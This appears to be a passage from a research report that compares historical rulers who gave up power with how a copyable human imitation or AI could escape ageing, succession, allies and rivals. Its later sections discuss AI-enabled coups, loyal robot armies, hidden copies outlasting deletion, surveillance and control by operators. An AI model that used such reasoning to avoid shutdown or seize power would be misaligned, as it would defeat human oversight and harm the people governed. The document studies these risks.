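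### When a short horizon makes rule worse

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic argument for preferring a ruler who expects to last. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit, who controls one territory and expects to stay, does better by taking only part of what people produce. He may protect them from other thieves and build roads, since he will share in the extra output. But if he expects to lose the territory soon, he has the same reason to plunder as a roving bandit.

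Suppose the farmers on General Marrow's island own tools and livestock worth $300 million. Marrow can seize everything now, or she can collect $30 million a year in tax for as long as she rules. If she discounts future income by 3% a year and her yearly hazard of losing office is h, the tax is worth about

$30 million/(h + 0.03).

With the average dictator's hazard of 0.083, the tax is worth $265 million, so she does better by seizing the farmers' property. Without ageing, her hazard falls to 0.0625 and the tax is worth $324 million, so she leaves the property alone. The purge that cuts her other risks by nine tenths would make the tax worth $828 million. By this reasoning, the farmers' property is safest when nobody can remove her.

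*No Country for Old Men*, a study of ageing dictators and economic growth, tests a similar idea. In Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's model, a dictator spreads the economy's resources over his expected reign, and growth falls when that expected reign shortens, whether from illness or political danger. Their data on dictators in 116 countries support the prediction. Their analysis accounts for lasting differences between individual dictators, so the result doesn't simply come from worse people ruling at older ages.

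An ageing dictator may also become less competent, which could reduce growth even if he never thought about how long he had left. By contrast, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found faster growth in the year a leader died of a chronic illness. Perhaps growth slows as a ruler ages and then recovers briefly when his allies are about to desert him, but neither study establishes this.

Even if Olson is right, a ruler who expects to rule for a long time has reason to protect what she can tax, but little else. Suppose Marrow's farmers would produce $120 million a year without taxes and cut production in proportion to the tax rate t. Her revenue is then 120t(1 − t) million dollars, which is highest when t is 50%. At that rate, the farmers produce $60 million and hand over half of it. An undying Marrow who cared only about revenue would choose the same rate every year and would have no reason to lower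 it for the farmers' benefit or let them vote on it.

A longer future also makes power more valuable. If a rival overthrows her, a ruler who expected to rule for 160 more years loses far more revenue than one who expected five. The ruler with the longer future therefore has more reason to treat her allies well if they can still punish her, as Boix and Svolik's model implies. Egorov and Sonin's model implies that she also has more reason to kill a defeated rival who might return. And she would give up more by retiring than any past ruler who knew she would soon have to leave anyway.

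## When rulers gave up power freely, what part did restraint play?

A few rulers have given up great power when nobody was visibly forcing them to. The Roman dictator Sulla sent away his bodyguards and walked home, the emperor Charles V retired to a monastery, and George Washington went back to his farm. These men aged and had enemies, so each may have had reasons to leave that had little to do with restraint, even though people often cite them as proof that humans can hold great power and let it go.

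Five questions help to bring out those reasons:

1. Was the ruler old or ill? Someone with little time left gives up little by going early.
2. Was removal likely? A ruler who expects a coup may retire to avoid it.
3. Was a safe exit on offer? A ruler who is sure of keeping her life, freedom and property risks less by leaving.
4. Did the ruler choose the successor? Handing power to a son or a loyal deputy can be a way of keeping it in the family or the party.
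5. Did the ruler's influence continue? Someone who still gives orders has not given up much.

Restraint is the best explanation for a ruler giving up power only when little else explains it. Old age and the threat of removal count most heavily against it, because a ruler who left only for these reasons would have stayed without them, so her departure depended on those checks. A safe exit counts less against restraint, since even a very restrained ruler may need one before she dares to leave. A ruler who chose her successor or kept her influence may still have shown restraint, but she gave up less than the change of title suggests.

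### Seven rulers, eight departures

Washington appears twice in the table because he gave up command of an army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797.

| Ruler | Old or ill? | Removal likely? | Safe exit? | Chose successor? | Influence afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulla, 81–79 BC | 57–59, health disputed | No | Yes | No, elections | Some |
| Diocletian, 305 | About 60, recently very ill | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Little |
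| Charles V, 1555–56 | 55, severe gout | Unlikely, but he had lost control of Germany | Yes | Yes, son and brother | Some, by letter |
| Washington, 1783 | 51, healthy | No, but his army was going home | Yes | No | Great prestige |
| Washington, 1797 | 65, felt his age | No | Yes | No, election | Some |
| Nyerere, 1985 | 63, no known illness | Unlikely | Yes | Yes | Yes, led the party until 1990 |
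| Lee Kuan Yew, 1990 | 67, no known illness | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in cabinet until 2011 |
| Fourth king of Bhutan, 2006 | 51, healthy | No | Yes | Yes, eldest son | Probably some |

Illness explains much of why the two emperors gave up power. Diocletian was so sick in the winter before he abdicated that people in his capital thought he had died. The Christian writer Lactantius, who hated him, claims that his deputy Galerius then threatened him with civil war. But Diocletian had already been building a palace to retire to, and he made his co-emperor Maximian step down on the same day, which suggests he planned to abdicate before he fell ill. He also did lose his power. When another emperor banished Diocletian's daughter a few years later, he begged in vain for her return.

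Charles V had such bad gout that he leaned on a young nobleman's shoulder during his abdication speech in Brussels. Rebellious German princes had nearly captured him three years earlier. His son Philip took over Spain and the Netherlands, and his brother Ferdinand succeeded him as emperor, so the family lost nothing. But many kings had gout and lost wars, and almost all of them stayed on the throne until they died. His illness may explain when he abdicated, but not why he did so when others in his position stayed.

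The main doubt about Nyerere and Lee is how much power they gave up. In *Only In It for Power and Wealth?*, a dissertation on dictators' motives, Thorsen (2020) concludes that both men stepped down voluntarily. Nyerere's socialist policies had wrecked Tanzania's economy, and he admitted that they had failed and that somebody else should take over. He was still popular, and specialists on the country agree that he could have stayed for many more years. His successor, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, was a known advocate of economic reform. If Nyerere had only wanted to keep governing through a deputy, he would hardly have picked someone likely to reverse his policies.

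But Nyerere kept the chairmanship of the ruling party for another five years. According to Jiang and colleagues, he also left behind a network of army and security officers who were loyal to him and acted as a counterweight to Mwinyi. Leaving may also have appealed to Nyerere because it spared him from carrying out reforms he had long opposed. Western donors had grown impatient, and Mwinyi had to accept the demands of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

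Lee was popular and Singapore was prospering when he stepped down as prime minister. He had spent years pushing colleagues of his own generation into retirement, and by 1988 he was the only one left. But stepping down was closer to changing jobs than to giving up power, since he stayed in the cabinet for two more decades and his son became prime minister in 2004. Jiang and colleagues quote a 1988 speech in which Lee promised to intervene even from his sickbed: if "I feel that something is going wrong, I will get up."

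### Sulla

Sulla is hard to judge because he had almost unlimited power, seemed safe from his enemies and still resigned. After he won a civil war, a law of 82 BC made him dictator to write laws and restore the republic. He could put any citizen to death, his decisions had the force of law, and he commanded every Roman army. Earlier dictators had to resign within six months, but Sulla had no fixed term. The historian Appian, who wrote more than two centuries later, was amazed that Sulla gave up all this power without compulsion, and to the people he had tyrannized rather than to his sons.

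Roman custom makes Sulla's resignation less surprising. Vervaet (2018), in *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship*, argues that Romans always expected a dictator to resign once he had finished his task, and that Sulla accepted this duty from the start. He could have made himself dictator for life, as Julius Caesar later did, but he chose an office that was supposed to end. Historians disagree on the date of his resignation, placing it anywhere from the middle of 81 to the summer of 79 BC, and Vervaet favours the beginning of 79.

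The custom was a weak check on Sulla because nobody could enforce it. Only he could decide when he had restored the republic, so he could have delayed his resignation for as long as he liked. Following the custom anyway fits the definition of restraint. It also served his aims, since a ruler who wants his laws to last may have to obey them himself. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen thought that Sulla saw how dangerous a permanent military dictatorship would be to the institutions he had just created.

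Sulla's exit was also unusually safe, because he had published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward and had settled his veterans on land across Italy. As Mommsen describes the resignation, Sulla dismissed his armed attendants and invited any citizen to demand an account of his actions. Nobody spoke, and he walked home with a few friends through a crowd that had torn down his house eight years before. People may have kept silent out of respect, but many of those with the strongest grievances were dead.

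Sulla's health in retirement is uncertain. Mommsen writes in *The History of Rome* that he was still vigorous when he died at 59, little more than a year after retiring, but the Greek biographer Plutarch describes a long and disgusting disease. Plutarch also recounts that, the day before he died, Sulla summoned a local magistrate who was putting off paying a public debt and had him strangled. If the story is true, Sulla could still have people killed as a private citizen.

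Sulla probably showed restraint about holding office, but he showed almost none about killing. A ruler's willingness to give up power is therefore weak evidence that she will use it gently while she has it.

### Washington

In March 1783, unpaid American officers camped at Newburgh, New York, talked of defying Congress, and Washington persuaded them not to. That December he resigned his command and went home to Virginia. He was 51, healthy and by far the most admired man in the country, so old age can't explain his resignation, and nobody was about to remove him.

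It is less clear whether Washington had supreme power to give up. Most of his soldiers had already left. The thirteen states had their own governments and militias, and Congress could hardly pay an army, so a general who tried to rule all of them might soon have failed. Washington turned down a chance to seize power, which suggests restraint, but a ruler who already controls a country and its revenue faces a bigger temptation than he did.

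By 1796 George Washington had been president for nearly eight years. The electors had chosen him unanimously twice, the constitution set no limit on terms, and he could very probably have won a third. He gave his age as a reason for leaving, writing in his Farewell Address that "the increasing weight of years admonishes me more and more" that he needed to retire. He died less than three years after leaving office, so a third term would probably have lasted until his death.

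He also explains in the Address that he had hoped to retire before the previous election, when he was 60, but stayed because of trouble abroad and the advice of people he trusted. This suggests that age strengthened a wish he already had. He disliked much of the work and resented attacks in the newspapers. Someone who finds power tiresome may give it up without any special virtue, and might find it less tiresome in a younger body.

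Washington also had no children of his own. In a discarded draft of his first inaugural address, he wrote that he had "no family to build in greatness upon my Country's ruins." He offered this as a reason to trust him, which assumes that even a good man might misuse power for the sake of a son. The draft doesn't show what he would have done if he had had one. He wrote it with an aide's help to reassure the public, so it isn't a private confession. Still, it is a reason not to credit his character alone for his giving up power.

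If Washington had never aged, he would probably still have left office eventually, because he had wanted to retire years earlier and had given up command of the army when he was young enough to keep it. Whether he would have left in 1797 is much less certain.

### The king of Bhutan

Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, comes closest to passing the whole test. He inherited an absolute monarchy in 1972, when he was 16. In 1998 he handed daily government to a council of ministers and gave the national assembly the power to remove a king by a two-thirds vote. Three years later he ordered the drafting of a constitution. He abdicated in December 2006, at 51, and his subjects elected a parliament in 2008. The new constitution requires every king to retire at 65.

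He had no known illness, no general was threatening him, and many of his subjects asked him to stay. He could have expected another 25 years on the throne. Lee and Nyerere handed the same powers to someone else, but he had permanently reduced the powers of the king.

Concern for his dynasty could partly explain why the king of Bhutan gave up power. Neighbouring Sikkim lost its monarchy and its independence in 1975, when India absorbed it. In Nepal, mass protests forced the king to give up direct rule in April 2006. A far-sighted monarch might conclude that his family would keep the throne longest if he surrendered power before anyone demanded it. The king of Bhutan began his reforms well before the crisis in Nepal, but he may have had the general danger in mind. His 26-year-old son succeeded him, so he could leave without his family losing the throne.

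A ruler can find it easier to leave power if he has a son to give it to, as the king did. It can also be easier if he has no son to keep it for, as in Washington's case, so succession is hard to interpret.

In the early 1990s the king's government forced out many Nepali-speaking residents, and around 100,000 people ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. Like Sulla, he treated some of his subjects harshly and later gave up power he could have kept. But concern for his dynasty didn't require a healthy king of 51 to step down himself, so his own disposition probably played a larger part than the ruler's did in any of the other cases.

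### What obituaries say about motives

Famous cases don't show how common such rulers are, so Thorsen tried to estimate this from the obituaries of 297 dictators who had held power for at least six months and had ruled at some time between 1945 and 2008. She used up to four obituaries for each, mostly from major American and British newspapers, and rated each dictator on a four-point scale from very selfish to very ideological. She put 25% in the most ideological category. The obituaries of 43% contained a direct statement that the dictator had ideological aims or cared about the people.

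These figures are evidence against the common assumption that all dictators want only power and money, but they depend heavily on Thorsen's judgement. A second person scored 50 of the dictators from the same obituaries and agreed with her overall score in 26 cases. Thorsen had given the more ideological score in 20 cases and the less ideological one in only two. She then reviewed the disagreements, but the lopsided pattern suggests that a different reader might have got a figure well below 25%.

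Ideology is also very different from restraint. One of Thorsen's three detailed examples of an ideological dictator is Pol Pot, whose regime killed about a fifth of Cambodia's eight million people. Thorsen points out that even ideological dictators rarely step down, partly because they would lose the means to carry out their ideas.

Her count of departures is more useful here. She found that 7% of the dictators, or about 20 people, left completely voluntarily, and another 22% partly so. A dictator who accepted defeat in an election when he might have stayed by force would count as partly voluntary. The second reader agreed with her about how voluntary the departure was in 37 of the 50 cases, and the disagreements went about equally in both directions. Most of those who left completely voluntarily were either strongly ideological, like Nyerere and Lee, or soldiers who held elections and chose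 not to run, like Pedro Aramburu of Argentina.

For Thorsen, a departure is voluntary if nobody forced it and the ruler could have stayed without a high risk to his life and well-being. That covers the threat of removal, but it leaves out old age, the choice of successor and continuing influence. The omission matters for what we can infer. In her case studies, Thorsen starts with a 30% chance that a dictator is strongly ideological and updates it with each piece of evidence. She assumes that at most 5% of selfish dictators would step down voluntarily, and that ideological ones would do so somewhat more often, though still less than a third of the time. If we take 5% and 20%, the chance that a dictator who steps down is ideological rises to

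(0.3 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 63%.

But suppose selfish dictators would also leave 20% of the time if they could keep a cabinet seat, a comfortable income and a say over their successor. The result then stays at 30%, so stepping down on such terms, as Lee did, is no evidence of the motive.

Thorsen also found that dictators with the most personal control over their regimes were the least likely to leave voluntarily. On a scale from 0 (forced) to 2 (voluntary), they scored roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points lower than dictators with the least personal control. These rulers resemble established autocrats, whose allies can no longer remove them. Perhaps the kind of person who gathers that much power won't give it up, or perhaps these rulers have made too many enemies to retire safely. The result is evidence against the idea that rulers become more willing to leave once their colleagues stop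 threatening them.

### Trading power for a safe retirement

If fear keeps some rulers in office, a credible promise of safety might persuade them to leave. Tanaka (2016), in *Retirement Planning for Dictators*, argues that many have made this trade. A dictator who allows a competitive election may lose it, but he gains some legitimacy, making it awkward for foreign governments or domestic opponents to punish him. He may also bargain for immunity from prosecution or a new post. Before Ghana's first competitive election under Jerry Rawlings, a new constitution protected members of his regime from prosecution at home. Augusto Pinochet of Chile secured a seat in the senate for life, but the immunity that came with it did not protect him in the end.

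Tanaka studied how autocrats lost power between 1946 and 2004. Of those who had held a competitive election, 63.5% left safely, compared with 39.7% of those who had not. In a fuller analysis of the years from 1960, Tanaka gave extra weight to the autocrats who had not held elections but most resembled those who had. Holding an election still raised the likelihood of a safe exit by about 34%.

Part of this link arises because Tanaka counts an exit as safe if Archigos codes it as regular. Losing an election is a regular exit, so holding elections will raise the number of regular exits even if it protects nobody afterwards. Tanaka also counts natural deaths and suicides as regular, although a dictator who died naturally in office had not retired. The idea of a trade is believable, but these figures don't show how many dictators left because of one.

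The dictators who most need a promise of safety may be the least able to get one. In a game-theoretic model by Debs (2010), the people who oust a leader may kill him because he can't credibly promise not to use violence against them later. The greater his capacity for violence, the more likely they are to kill him. A loyal private army may therefore make a ruler more afraid to leave.

Rulers may be safer giving up power if they leave a constitution behind. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) studied transitions to democracy from 1875 to 2004 and found that outgoing dictators were less likely to be severely punished if they had imposed a constitution that outlasted their rule. Sulla also retired under laws he had written.

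A ruler who leaves in return for immunity is responding to an incentive, so we need not credit her with restraint. But if a promise of safety is enough to make her go, she was staying in office out of fear rather than a limitless appetite for power.

Old age makes these trades harder to interpret. Tanaka (2018) argues in *Aging gracefully?* that older dictators are more likely to hold competitive elections, because the people around an ageing ruler have less to gain from supporting him and become less predictable. When an old dictator negotiates a safe exit, his age may have caused both the negotiation and the departure.

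### Former rulers who keep some power

Former leaders often stay close to power. Baturo's *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders* traces the careers of 1,171 leaders of democracies and dictatorships who left office between 1960 and 2010. Among those who avoided exile and prison, almost half remained in politics and about a third retired completely. Most of the others went into business, charities, universities, public service or international organizations. Baturo argues that leaders find it easier to leave if they can look forward to another career, and that dictators often can't.

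To test their idea that retired leaders act as a temporary check on their successors, Jiang and colleagues studied 472 changes of leader in autocracies between 1950 and 2019. In 181 (about 38%), the old leader left alive and by consent. This share is much larger than Thorsen's 7%, partly because they count leaving under a party's retirement rules as consent. They also count each change of leader, so countries that replace their leaders often contribute more cases.

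Jiang and colleagues compared the same incumbent before and after his most influential living predecessor died, usually of natural causes, to separate the former ruler's effect from that of his regime. The incumbent's power, measured by mentions in print, rose after the predecessor's death. A living predecessor of average strength reduced the incumbent's power by about a sixth of a standard deviation within a year and about a quarter within five years.

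Former rulers seem to exert this influence mainly through appointments. Incumbents with a powerful living predecessor brought fewer newcomers into their cabinets, and ministers the predecessor had chosen had more influence. The effect was clearest in regimes with a ruling party and nearly absent where one person dominated. In Mexico, President Miguel Alemán was considering a second term, against the country's custom, but backed down when former president Lázaro Cárdenas organized members of the ruling party behind a rival candidate.

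These results weaken many apparent examples of restraint, because a ruler who can choose his successor's colleagues has kept part of his power. But he has still lost some power, since he has to work through other people and his influence depends on how they regard him. A retired ruler can protect limits on power as well as his own interests, as Cárdenas did.

### How much was restraint?

Even if we knew everything about every case, we couldn't express the part restraint played as a single percentage, because a check and a disposition can both be necessary for the same departure. Suppose that 100 ageing rulers retire. Thirty are so ill that anyone in their place would have left. Sixty leave because they are old and also unusually willing to let go, and would have stayed if either had been missing. Ten would have left at any age. Ageing was then necessary in 90 cases and willingness in 70,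 which add up to more than 100 because both were necessary in 60. If we want to know how many of these rulers would have left without ageing, the answer is the ten who would have left at any age.

Charles V probably belongs with the sixty, and perhaps Washington in 1797 does too. Their restraint was real, but they may not have acted on it until they were physically tired.

We can't tell from rulers' own explanations why they gave up power. A ruler who fears a coup has good reason to say she is tired, and one who is dying may prefer to talk about duty. Washington's remarks about his age may have been a polite way to avoid discussing his critics. Nyerere's admission that he had failed is more believable because it embarrassed him, but it could also have helped his reputation.

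The best evidence about restraint would come from rulers who were healthy, secure and free of serious rivals, but there have been very few of them. Of the eight rulers in the table, only Sulla and the king of Bhutan come close, and both also had political reasons to leave. We know about them because they left, so we would also have to count similar rulers who stayed. Suppose historians agreed on a complete list of 40 healthy, secure rulers, and two of them had retired. The observed rate would be 5%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

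Thorsen's counts give another rough range, from zero to 29%, for the share of dictators who would leave through restraint alone. The share is zero if none of those who left voluntarily would have gone without ageing and rivals, and 29% if all of those who left completely or partly voluntarily would still have gone. The true share is probably much nearer zero. Some of the 7% who left completely voluntarily kept a great deal of influence, and soldiers like Aramburu governed alongside other officers who could have turned on them. A few per cent seems a reasonable guess, but it is only a guess. The share among people in general could be higher, since people who dislike power rarely become dictators.

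Even 29% isn't a firm upper limit, because some of the other dictators may have stayed only out of fear. Once Pol Pot had begun his genocide, he had little chance of retiring without exile or death, even if he wanted to. Rulers like him would have been freer to leave if nobody had threatened them. But a ruler who is safe from a coup while in office can still be in danger from her victims after she leaves, so to be free to go, she has to be safe as a private person too. Sulla was safe because he had killed so many of his enemies and given land to his soldiers. The king of Bhutan was safe mainly because few people wanted to harm him.

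## Which of these checks would a copyable human imitation escape?

Sulla and the king of Bhutan each had one body, which could age, fall ill or be assassinated. A human imitation is a file that can run on any suitable hardware. Copying the file removes natural death almost completely and makes an heir much less necessary. It does less to remove the need for allies or the threat from rivals. To escape those two checks, an imitation also needs machines that do the work of soldiers and officials, and enough power that nobody else can stop it.

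### Backups and ageing

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that human-level AI would allow an institution to keep the same goals for millions of years. Part of their argument is that, although hardware occasionally corrupts data, a computer can keep several copies of a file and correct any that disagree with the majority. If each copy independently has a 1% chance per year of an error in a particular bit, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Each further pair of copies cuts the chance roughly thirtyfold.

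A fire or an earthquake can destroy a whole data centre, so the owner also has to keep copies in many places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the chance that natural disasters will cause human extinction or permanent collapse this century. Nuclear-powered computers could survive some disasters that people might not, such as a volcanic eruption that blocked the sun for several years.

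In the hazard calculation for human rulers, ageing kept the average reign below about 48 years, even if rivals posed no threat. An imitation with backups has no such limit, and it is also much harder to assassinate. The bomb planted in Munich in 1939 would probably have killed Hitler if it had exploded 13 minutes earlier, but one bomb couldn't destroy an imitation with copies in ten cities.

However, an imitation's enemies can steal it, which no king had to worry about. Keeping more copies protects an imitation against loss but makes theft more likely. If ten sites each have a 1% chance per year of losing a copy to a spy, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is nearly 10% a year. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of uploads, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects most uploads to fear theft because it could lead to torture, slavery or the exposure of their secrets. A rival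 government could also run a stolen copy thousands of times to find out how the original would respond to a threat or a bribe.

Hanson also doubts that uploads would stay mentally young. He argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to a particular environment, become less flexible with experience. He expects an upload to become uncompetitive and retire within a few centuries of its own experience. If the limit were 300 years of experience, an upload running at five times human speed would reach it in 60 calendar years. At a thousand times human speed, which he expects to be typical, it would take less than four months. A very fast imitation could therefore lose its mental flexibility much sooner, in calendar time, than a human ruler does.

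Nobody has lived for 300 years, so this is a guess based on shorter lives. Even if it is right, inflexibility is a much weaker check than death. Human dictators often stay in office as their faculties decline, and they lose power only if somebody can take it from them. An imitation could also restart from a copy saved when it was younger.

### A successor who is the same person

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a stored mind could replace a line of successors. He imagines a world power that wants a constitution to last forever. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, and stores copies of that AI in several places. Later AIs may change as they learn, so the world power reloads the original from time to time to check that their goals still match the original's. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts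 of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

A stored imitation of a ruler could do the same job. If the running version of General Marrow fails, her staff can start a backup. Hanson thinks uploads could afford to save themselves at least once every five subjective minutes, so the backup would remember almost every promise she had made. Her supporters would know who would rule next and wouldn't need an heir to reassure them. No crown prince would have a following or a reason to take power early. Subjects would also lose the opportunities that the deaths of lords gave the cities of Brabant.

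Disagreement between the versions is harder to interpret. Suppose Marrow's staff store a copy of her in the twelfth year of her rule. By the fortieth year, the running Marrow believes that the island's towns should elect their own councils, an idea she used to hate. If the staff restart the stored Marrow and ask whether her later self has gone wrong, she will probably say yes. But the later Marrow may have learned something. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a change of values from a sensible response to new information. They suggest starting many copies of the original, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting the copies compare their conclusions. If the answer depends on the order, it is probably unreliable.

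Somebody also has to act on the answer. If the later Marrow controls whether her earlier self runs, she can avoid the problem by never starting that copy. If her guards would obey the earlier Marrow, she has a rival with a strong claim to the throne, and whoever decides what that rival hears has a lot of influence. The succession problem could then return as a quarrel between two versions of one person. It would restrain the later Marrow less than an ordinary succession would, because no death makes it necessary to choose a new ruler, and a stored rival can't plot while she is switched off.

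Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that immortality doesn't keep anyone's values stable. He points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". This is a good reason to expect a running imitation to change. It applies less to a stored original, since the file can stay exactly as it was. But a mind saved in 1950 would need a long education before it could govern in 2050, and the education might change it.

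Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about preventing such changes than about storage. They suggest that an institution that feared drift enough could stop investigating new philosophical ideas and even halt technological progress. A government with competitors could hardly risk halting progress, since its competitors would soon have better weapons.

### Soldiers and officials who can't refuse

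Ceauşescu fell within days because his army stopped using force against the crowds. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how the possibility of refusal restrains governments even when nobody rebels. A government can't do too much harm to the people from whom it recruits its police and soldiers, because those police and soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can refuse particular orders, and officials use their own judgement when applying laws. Governments also need people's work and taxes, which gives them a reason to educate their subjects and grant them rights.

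Kulveit and his colleagues cite states funded by oil revenue as examples of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. Such states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and their citizens take less part in politics. Boix and Svolik's results for oil exporters don't clearly support this. Oil states also still need human soldiers, so they are at best a mild version of a state run by machines.

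In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what would happen if AI systems did this work and obeyed a single person. In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The manufacturer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody makes clear which takes priority. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots may obey it. The robots wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Afterwards, the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped with the coup.

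Finnveden and colleagues distinguish rebellions that the ruler's essential supporters launch or allow from those that succeed despite the supporters' resistance. Most of the removals in Svolik's data were of the first kind, which reliably loyal machines would eliminate. To rebel successfully against a government defended by such machines, people would need comparable force and would have to organize without the government noticing.

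Secrecy could become very difficult. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case in which an AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably do at least as much computation as a human brain. Watching one person for a year would therefore have cost about $88,000. They report that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so at that rate the cost after ten years would be between about $300 and $15,000. The watchers would have to be ordinary AI systems, since an upload needs thousands of chips. A government that only wanted to prevent a rebellion could manage with far less surveillance.

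A human president with an obedient robot army would be just as free of soldiers who might refuse orders as a human imitation with one, though she would still grow old. An imitation without robots would depend on human soldiers as much as Ceauşescu did. It would have no body of its own, and it might find it harder than a familiar general to win their loyalty.

### Could copies be their own coalition?

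A ruler who can copy himself has another way to do without allies. MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely if outsiders did not interfere. In selectorate theory's terms, the ruler's winning coalition would contain only himself, so he would no longer have to share revenue with anyone else.

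But copies of Stalin might not have obeyed the one in power. Every copy would remember being the supreme ruler, and only one would still hold that position. Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of one brain could come into conflict because people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy would pursue its own happiness. The other copies would also know better than anyone what the ruling Stalin did to colleagues he no longer needed.

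Copies resemble one another so closely that they may rebel together or not at all. Suppose a ruler is guarded by ten commanders, each with a 20% chance of wanting a coup, and a coup needs six of them to succeed. The chance that at least six want one is about 0.6% if they are different people who decide independently, but 20% if they are copies in the same situation who always reach the same decision. Human plotters also have to guess how their colleagues feel, and they may approach an informer by mistake. A copy can make a good guess by asking what it would do itself. As the copies' experiences diverge, they become more like ordinary officers, whose decisions vary more and are harder for one another to predict.

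Marrow might therefore prefer to copy a devoted subordinate instead of herself. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how this could work with uploads. The ruler saves an upload whose motives she trusts, tests copies of it in staged situations, and then runs as many as she needs to staff the army, the bureaucracy and the police. She deletes each copy after a short time, before experience can change its loyalties, and starts a fresh one from the same save.

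The copies have to accept deletion, and Shulman gives some reasons to think they might. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that she dies. Someone who holds the first view might regard deletion as little worse than forgetting a day. Others might accept it for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. But a person who clings to power partly because he is afraid to die is unlikely to volunteer, so copies of many of the worst dictators might be unsuitable for such a group.

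In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) replies that keeping copies alike has serious drawbacks. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine their knowledge in one mind. Suppose an imitation takes six months to learn how to run a ministry. If the ruler replaces it with a fresh copy every two years, a learner is in charge a quarter of the time, or half the time if she replaces it every year. She could save a new version after the training, as Shulman suggests, but that version has already had six months to change.

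Hanson adds that teams and firms share values more closely than nations do, and he sees no reason why copying would make a whole civilization agree that closely. He thinks organizations of uploads would be at most somewhat larger than ours. His argument is most convincing where competitors punish inefficiency. A government without competitors can tolerate badly run ministries for a long time, as many dictatorships have.

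### Chips, electricity and operators

By the 2026 memo's estimates, an army of a million uploads would need at least 10 billion H100 chips, but a million copies built on a language model would need only about 8 to 16 million. MacAskill's regime of Stalins is therefore much more plausible with a language model that has learned to behave like Stalin than with uploads.

The chips need electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually replacement. A king could flee to the mountains with a few followers, but an imitation in a data centre stops when someone cuts the power. The people who run the data centre can also slow the imitation down or control what it sees and hears. They can even restart it from last year's save, erasing its memory of the time since, which no courtier could do to a king.

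Controlling what an imitation perceives could discourage it from plotting. Hanson expects uploads to agree to occasional tests in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality. An upload that suddenly had a perfect opportunity for a coup would suspect a test, which he thinks would make uploads especially loyal in unusual situations. A human general can suspect a trap too, but she can usually be sure that her army is real. This check works only while somebody else controls what the imitation perceives.

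Switching an imitation off is much easier than making sure that no copy survives. A deposed king grows old in exile and his supporters drift away, but a hidden copy of an imitation would be unchanged after fifty years if its supporters maintained the storage. To remove an imitation for good, its opponents would have to find every copy or keep control of all the hardware that could run one.

Because the imitation needs an operator, we need to ask who can stop the operator as well as who can stop the imitation. If a president owns ten thousand obedient copies of a brilliant general, her power to delete them whenever she likes is a very strict check on them, but there might be almost no checks on her. Aging would still limit her rule, unless she had an imitation of herself ready to take over.

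### Power that nobody can match

The argument that a copyable imitation would escape the old checks depends on how much power it or its owner has. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could survive for a very long time if it had no military or economic equal, could produce any number of reliably loyal agents, and tried to stay in power for as long as it could. They make no claim about how likely such an institution is. If the copies drifted apart, their loyalty would become less reliable, and a ruler with enough restraint wouldn't try to stay in power. The table shows how much depends on having no equal, though the imitation escapes natural death in every row.

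| Position of the imitation | Who can refuse its orders | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Works for a company on rented hardware | The company's staff | The company, the hardware's owner, courts and police |
| Governs a state with human soldiers and officials | Soldiers and officials | Operators of its hardware, the public, other states |
| Governs a state with loyal machines and its own hardware | Almost nobody | Other states |
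| Has loyal machines, its own hardware and no equal anywhere | Almost nobody | Nobody |

An imitation in the first row is probably easier to stop than any king. In the third row, other states are the main check left, and they would protect themselves better than they protected the imitation's subjects. MacAskill points out that technology might make defence permanently much easier than attack, so that each ruler could hold his own territory indefinitely. The world could then have many rival rulers and no check on how any of them treated his own subjects.

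Hanson mainly objects that immortality does not itself lead to the last row. He finds it easy to imagine a decentralized world of competing immortals, and notes that bacteria compete even though biologists until recently thought of individual bacteria as immortal. He thinks a takeover would require a single AI to get far ahead of everyone else, which he doubts will happen. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, similarly asked whether natural selection wouldn't keep changing which values won if several undying rulers with conflicting values fought one another.

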